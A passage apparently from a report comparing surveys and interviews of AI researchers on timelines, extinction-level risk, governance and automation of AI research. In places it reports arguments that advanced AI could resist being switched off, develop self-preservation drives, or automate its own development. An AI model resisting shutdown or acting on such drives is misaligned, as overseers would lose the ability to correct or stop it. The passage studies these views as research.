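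The answers to that question showed little support for slowing down: 35% preferred slower progress, 39% faster progress and 27% the current speed. The team also asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A team trying to cause alarm would be unlikely to ask this or publish the result. Grace's views have influenced which subjects the survey covers, but there is little sign that they have affected the answers.

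### Who answered

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ignored an invitation to take the survey. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't respond to strangers who email asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey therefore attracts junior people and people "keen to have their voices heard".

She was right that senior researchers were less likely to respond. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as invitees in general. But this had little effect on the results. Among all respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with over 1,000 citations and 56% of those with over 10,000. Respondents who had spent at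 least 20 years in their field were somewhat less worried, at 48%.

Mitchell also criticised the team for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. The survey's results therefore don't show how researchers who publish only there would have answered.

The most serious criticism of the sampling is that worried people are more likely to respond. Grace's best evidence against this comes from respondents who said they had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They had discussed the subject a few times at most, so they were unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey to promote a cause. Their median probability for an extinction-level outcome was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs.

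People had few chances to leave because they disliked the questions. Of the 3,270 who opened the 2023 survey, 492 left without answering anything. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Grace calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if the people who dropped out or skipped the extinction question were the least concerned.

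This evidence rules out a crowd of activists as the source of the result, but it doesn't show that the 85% who never answered hold the same views. The median for everyone invited would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of the non-respondents would have given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, a fairly small difference from the 58% of respondents who did. It might fall only to 3% or 4%, which would hardly change the overall conclusion, but "at least 5%" is less secure than Grace's FAQ implies.

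The known imbalances in the sample could skew the results in either direction. Women were underrepresented and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia were also underrepresented, and their median for an extinction-level outcome was 10%, twice that of Europeans and North Americans. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only 12 people used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI or less attention to "systemic problems".

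About 95% of the 2,778 respondents answered one of the three versions of the extinction question. Some critics have claimed that only a handful did, probably because they saw that only 655 people answered the 100-year version and concluded that the rest had skipped it. The software had given the others a different version. The criticism is stronger for the 2022 survey, in which only 149 people answered the basic version and 162 answered the one about control.

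### What an answer of 5% means

Grace concedes that the team can't tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. The team added disempowerment to include futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control of their fate. Some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction, and Grace suspects that AI researchers worry about those more often. Headlines in January 2024 reported the result as a "risk of extinction," which she accepts can mislead.

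A respondent who writes 5% may also mean something far smaller. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues reported an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Some first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the ordinary way.

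Grace replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which they can't all have meant as tiny numbers, and that only one study has found the effect. She does think many of the 0% and 1% answers stand for small fractions of a percent, but correcting these would not change the median.

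Her reply counters the idea that respondents are rounding up, but it is weaker against the possibility that they have no firm number in mind and are influenced by the question's format. A percentage scale may raise their answers and a list of rare accidents may lower them, and nobody knows which gives the better estimate. AI researchers are more used to probabilities than the graduates in the experiment, but nobody has tried the "1 in X" version on them.

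Karger's team also asked specialists and forecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report a median of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among 88 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The AI experts' figure is close to the ESPAI result, especially as the question they answered left out disempowerment. The superforecasters' figure is about an eighth of the experts', which is a reason for caution about the ESPAI number, although a good record on short-term questions may not carry over to 2100.

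Dietterich doubts that most respondents perform "a careful risk analysis", and would rather see money go to research that assesses each risk and benefit. Grace largely agrees that the answers are rough guesses. She defends collecting them because governments have to act on some view of the future anyway, and because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried. Etzioni came close to claiming this in his 2016 article. The survey is good evidence against that claim, but a government can't use it to determine whether the risk is 5% or 0.5%.

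### The University College London survey

A team at University College London instead asked researchers to describe their worries in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on the survey, which the team ran in June and July 2024. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020, including some who only apply AI in other sciences or study its social effects, and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories, with up to three for each reply.

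The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Existential risk made up 3%. Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% leaves out a larger group who worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI (4%). Another 1% of replies went under disempowerment. Together, the three categories make up about 8% at most.

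O'Donovan and colleagues call their result a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. They criticise ESPAI for treating researchers as experts who can predict the future, and argue that its questions reveal little about how uncertain researchers are or how much they differ. The first criticism is fair, but in making the second they overlook much of what Grace's team published, including the full range of answers and ratings for 11 dangers.

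Grace counters that the London survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, while the 4% counts only the responses they analysed. The rates for completed surveys are about 5% for the London survey and 14% for ESPAI. The London team offered no payment and sent two reminders, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. Their sample is therefore more exposed to non-response bias than Grace's, although we don't know in which direction.

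Both results can be true, because they answer different questions. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe some day and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. ESPAI's own respondents show the same pattern, with 86% saying that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other of the 11 dangers they rated. The London figure therefore doesn't show that researchers consider extinction risk negligible.

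Researchers may not hold these probabilities firmly. Someone who had carefully concluded that humanity had a 5% chance of losing everything might be expected to name that as their greatest worry. Most researchers don't, perhaps because they consider the danger remote or beyond their influence, or perhaps because they came up with the 5% only when surveyed.

### Familiarity with safety research

How much researchers know about the arguments for AI risk may also affect their answers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tested this with 111 people, about 10% of the 1,090 emailed. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, and most of the few safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the work.

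Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from safety research and four from ordinary machine learning. One safety term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract's statement that only 21% had heard of it doesn't fit the detailed results.) No one was that unfamiliar with machine-learning algorithms, but 41% were that unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a more specialised topic.

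Respondents fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can always turn off, and tended to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. The first group knew less about safety research. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both.

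Field concludes that people who want to communicate the risks should start by explaining the basic concepts. This assumes that learning about the arguments makes researchers more concerned, but researchers who are already worried also have more reason to read about them. The ESPAI data are ambiguous in the same way. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median 9% chance of an extinction-level outcome, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. An appendix table shows a much wider gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. Those shares are hard to reconcile with the 38% for all respondents, because they would leave almost nobody in the middle group above 10%. The medians are therefore safer to use.

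## GovAI and other teams: governance, automation and interviews

Two of Grace's co-authors on the 2016 survey, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, helped run another survey of machine-learning researchers in 2019. They again asked for timeline forecasts, and also asked whom researchers trust to control AI, what military work they would refuse to do and how openly they should publish.

### Zhang, Dafoe and their centre

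At Yale, Dafoe studied peace between great powers and how reputation and honour lead states into war, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* profile. He then founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford. GovAI is now an independent nonprofit, and its *Team* page lists him as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at Google DeepMind.

Zhang was a doctoral student at Yale in 2016. After research posts at MIT and Cornell, Zhang joined Syracuse University in 2021 and is now an associate professor there, according to the Maxwell School's *Baobao Zhang* profile.

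Dafoe has been open about his concern. In 2016 he and Stuart Russell told Etzioni that experts do worry about existential risk. In *Select Recorded Talks*, he gives his mission as helping humanity "safely navigate the transition to advanced AI". He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that technology only creates options, and that military and economic competition forces people to take them. Once one group gains an advantage from a new technology, he argued, the others must adopt it or lose ground.

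According to Syracuse University's *Who Gets to Govern AI?*, Zhang has worked more on public opinion and jobs, and thinks the public should help make the rules for AI. In 2024 Zhang gave a talk titled "Messaging About Different AI Development Timelines Fails to Change the Public's Policy Preferences", which suggests that timeline surveys may not sway voters.

### Trust, weapons and publication

The GovAI team wrote to researchers who had papers at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and to everyone who had answered the 2016 survey. They gave one in ten respondents a $250 gift card. Their funders included Open Philanthropy and the Minerva Research Initiative, a US Defense Department programme for social science.

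Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) report in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that 524 of the 3,030 people invited (17%) answered at least part of the survey. The team's second paper reports a response rate of 20% (524 of 2,652), apparently because it excludes the 2016 respondents from the number invited. Respondents had weaker citation records than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities.

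Respondents rated how much they trusted organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Among American companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored relatively high and Facebook scored lowest. Dafoe had joined DeepMind by the time the second paper came out.

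The team compared these ratings with a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the public. They rated the United Nations higher than the public did, who gave it 1.06. The two surveys' wording differed a little, but probably not enough to explain gaps of this size.

Each respondent also rated five of 13 problems by how important it is for companies and governments to manage them carefully over the next ten years. Nearly all the problems averaged about 2.5 out of 3. The exception was competition between the US and China, which averaged 1.8 among researchers and 2.5 among the public. Such rivalry is central to the thinking of Dafoe, one of the survey's organisers, so the respondents were not just repeating his views. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the question's wording lowered the score, since someone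 can find the rivalry dangerous and still doubt that careful management by companies and governments would help. Researchers also rated value alignment, meaning AI that is safe, trustworthy and in line with human values, as less important than the public did.

Researchers' objections to military work depended on the kind of work. While 58% strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% felt that way about surveillance tools and only 6% about logistics. 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their own organisation took on autonomous weapons. These were only stated intentions, but some researchers had recently acted on similar views. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon image-analysis project, and Google decided not to renew its contract. In the survey, 59% supported that decision and 9% opposed it.

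When the survey went out, OpenAI was releasing its text generator GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. Respondents leaned towards this sort of caution. Most (59%) agreed that institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of potentially harmful work before publishing it. While 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% thought they must always share the trained model.

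In 2019, 68% of respondents wanted the field to give safety research more priority, up from just under half in 2016. But the team had changed the definition, which in 2016 covered research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, with long-term existential risk as one example. The new definition covered making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, and few engineers would oppose those goals. AI Impacts later found 70% support in its own series, where the wording changed much less, so the rise is probably real, though some of it may have come after 2019.

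### What the 2019 respondents forecast

In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues analysed the 296 responses with usable forecasts. They redefined HLMI as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, whereas Grace's definition required every task. The aggregate forecast, based on the median of the fitted curves' parameters, gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. When the team reanalysed the 2016 answers with the same method, the date was 2058.

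Zhang and colleagues conclude that opinion had been stable. This is doubtful, because machines will be able to do 90% of tasks, the new target, before they can do all of them. If opinion had not changed, the predicted date should have been earlier. Either researchers had become more cautious, or they paid little attention to the definition.

The people who answered in both years offer some evidence of growing caution. The team recontacted all 352 respondents from 2016, of whom 84 (24%) replied, and could match the HLMI forecasts of 49. These 49 saw the original definition again, and their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. The change is not statistically significant with so few people, but the comparison is still useful because it follows the same individuals, so a change in who answered can't explain the later date.

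Forecasts for particular tasks moved the other way, with 13 of 18 milestones dated earlier than in 2016, even though the team now asked when someone would publicly achieve each one and not just when it would be feasible. The forecast for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the one for doing well in the Putnam mathematics competition moved 29 years earlier. Each milestone drew only about 37 forecasts, so individual dates are uncertain. In AI Impacts' surveys, by contrast, the HLMI forecast shifted a lot between 2022 and 2023 while task forecasts changed little. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a respondent's milestone dates and their date for HLMI, which suggests that researchers don't base their forecasts for human-level AI on their forecasts for particular tasks.

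The 2019 survey also reproduced the framing effect: respondents who were asked to name years gave shorter timelines. The paper gives the difference as 57%, but that is the raw coefficient from a regression on a logarithmic scale, which converts to a difference of about 43%.

The median respondent gave a 2% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", compared with 5% in every AI Impacts round. Because so many respondents gave round numbers, a modest change in who responded could explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues also calculated an average outcome of 0.59, about midway between neutral (0) and "on balance good" (1). On this scale an extremely good outcome exactly cancels out extinction, so the average doesn't show how likely respondents thought the worst outcomes were.

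### Walsh: experts against the public

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney, suspected that Müller and Bostrom's dates were too early because so many of their respondents worked on AGI. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), he put their question about HLMI (machines that can do most professions) to three new groups: authors from two leading AI conferences, robotics researchers, and readers of a news article on *The Conversation*.

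Before giving dates, all respondents judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation within two decades. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had used the same 70 occupations to train the program behind their well-known estimate that 47% of US employment was at risk.

| | AI experts | Robotics experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 200 | 101 | 548 |
| 10% chance of HLMI (median) | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
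| 50% chance (median) | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% chance (median) | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |
| Occupations at risk, of 70 (mean) | 31.1 | 29.0 | 36.5 |

The last year listed on the form was 2100, followed by the options "after 2100" and "never", so the experts' 90% dates are best read as "some time after 2100".

The experts' 50% date was more than two decades later than the readers'. Walsh points out that Müller and Bostrom's pooled date of 2040 almost matches the non-expert readers' date. That supports his suspicion about the AGI group, although Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors had said 2050, which halves the gap with Walsh's experts.

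The readers were not representative of the public. Most had degrees, and more than a third lived in Australia. The invitation to take the survey came at the end of an article about a program beating top poker players, which also discussed Frey and Osborne's work. Reading the article may partly explain why they gave early dates.

Walsh concluded that society might have more time to adapt than people feared, and that researchers should dampen public expectations to avoid another "winter", when disappointed funders withdraw. Six years later, AI Impacts' respondents, using a stricter definition of HLMI, put it at 2047. That is closer to the date the readers gave than to the one Walsh's experts gave.

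### Gruetzemacher: how much of the work?

Ross Gruetzemacher and two colleagues at Auburn University avoided terms such as AGI and asked instead about the share of human tasks that AI could do. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) defined human tasks as all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do. Under this definition, AI might do half the tasks in a lawyer's job without eliminating the job. In the summer of 2018 the team approached randomly chosen attendees at ICML and IJCAI, two mainstream conferences in Stockholm, and at a gathering on human-level AI in Prague that included the annual AGI conference. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete answers (40%).

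The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of these tasks, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents then gave years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching higher thresholds. The median for a 50% chance was 10 years for half of all tasks, 25 years for 90% of them and 50 years for 99%. These answers are slightly inconsistent, since someone who expects 60% within ten years should think it more likely than not that AI will reach 50% by then. Nobody has a full list of paid tasks, so even the figure for 2018 was a guess.

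Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of tasks added 25 years, which shows how much the last few tasks matter. Yet the GovAI survey's 90% definition gave almost the same date as Grace's "every task". Respondents may notice such differences only when they see the thresholds one after another, as they did here. The ascending order may also have pushed them to space out their answers.

The results can be compared directly with GovAI's at the 90% threshold, which Gruetzemacher's respondents expected to be reached around 2043 and GovAI's, surveyed a year later, expected in 2060. Two differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Gruetzemacher and colleagues always fixed the probabilities and asked for years, which tends to produce earlier dates, and over a quarter of their respondents came from the Prague meeting, whose attendees gave shorter timelines with less uncertainty. The team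 took the results as a sign that experts expected major advances over the next decade, and hoped such forecasts would help governments prepare.

### What researchers think other researchers think

In May and June 2022, a team based largely at New York University surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree. The team borrowed the idea from surveys of philosophers. It published the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), with Samuel Bowman as senior author.

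They analysed answers from 327 people who had published at least twice in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those eligible. Of these respondents, 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's professional association, and 37% had found the survey through Twitter.

The largest gap between what respondents believed and what they guessed others believed concerned scaling. The statement they considered was that existing techniques, given the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Respondents guessed how many would agree by choosing a band, such as 40–60%, which the team counted as its midpoint. The average guess was 47%, nearly three times the 17% of respondents who agreed.

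Researchers guessed their colleagues' views on AGI much more accurately. Of those who took a side, 58% agreed that AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and the guesses showed a similar split. The team left AGI undefined and told people to use the term as they thought the field should.

In the survey, 36% of respondents agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Some respondents found the comparison far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder version, so Michael and colleagues think more than 36% are seriously concerned about harm from AI. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions, because people choose the training data and decide where to use the system.

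Because the statement contains the word "plausible", people who see a 1% chance of catastrophe and people who see a 50% chance could both agree with it. The 36% agreement rate therefore can't be compared with AI Impacts' median of 5%. The statement also covers cases in which nobody loses control of an advanced AI, such as a faulty warning system setting off a war. The team thought the result justified deeper discussion of such risks within NLP, but stressed that a majority vote can't settle these questions.

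### Gates's interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, wanted to hear researchers' reasons for their views, and interviewed 97 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 at random from people who submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and other people recommended the remaining five. Eighty-three of the 97 agreed to share anonymised transcripts.

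Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first, usually called the alignment problem, was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off.

Interviewees were divided on both arguments. Some who rejected the first expected researchers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or developers to catch any faults in testing before release. Others pointed out that people have alignment problems too. Many objected to the second, saying that nobody would design a system with such an incentive, or that human or AI overseers would step in. Seventeen volunteered that misuse worried them more than misaligned AI. A survey that collects only percentages would miss these reasons, and someone who answers 1% because they trust testing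 might change that answer if the testing turned out to be poor.

Three quarters of the interviewees thought humanity would build advanced AI eventually, but only about a quarter of all 97 interviewees put it within 50 years. AI Impacts surveyed authors from the same two conferences that year, and they gave an even chance of HLMI by 2060. Gates left the target vague, which may explain part of the difference. People may also be more likely to name later dates, or none, when they can talk freely than when they have to enter three years on a form.

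Of 30 interviewees who said at some point that advanced AI would never happen, nine went on to estimate when it might. Five to six months later, 51% of interviewees said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Field's 2025 survey left open whether hearing the arguments makes researchers more concerned. These results suggest that a single conversation can change researchers' beliefs, though not necessarily by making them more worried. Gates was also not a neutral interviewer, having presented the case that misaligned AGI could be an existential risk in a talk at Stanford that year and invited others to give their own versions.

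### The 2025 interviews: laboratories and universities

Three years later, Severin Field and two colleagues asked about a narrower danger, that AI will take over AI research. This could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, ever faster, until people are no longer needed. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics.

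Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would bring on every other danger sooner, and that laws and institutions would fall behind. In 2016, by contrast, AI Impacts' respondents typically thought such automation was at least 80 years away.

The figure of 20 in 25 is weak evidence about researchers in general, because the team invited 182 people and found many of them by searching for papers on intelligence explosions, or through personal contacts and an alignment training programme. Gates's random sample is much better for estimating how common a view is. The 2025 interviews are valuable because they include people inside the companies and show how their views differ from those of academics.

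Most researchers at the companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often saw major obstacles, such as the difficulty of coming up with original ideas or telling good ones from bad. Interviewees at the companies said their managers encouraged discussion of these scenarios. One doctoral student said that raising them at universities risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

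Interviewees offered several explanations. People at the companies have watched progress first-hand and seen earlier objections fail. But believers are also more likely to take jobs there, and sceptics noted that companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and they remember decades of broken promises about AI. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show which explanation matters most. Field and colleagues make no claim about what AI researchers agree on.

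Their counts are also rough. They had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sort the transcripts by position for the charts, and one author did the rest of the coding alone. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the models that are best at research to themselves, but in the detailed results the figure is half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly. Even the lower figure matters for one of the reassurances Gates heard in 2022, that testing before release would catch dangerous faults. If a company never releases its most capable model, outsiders may have no chance to test it.
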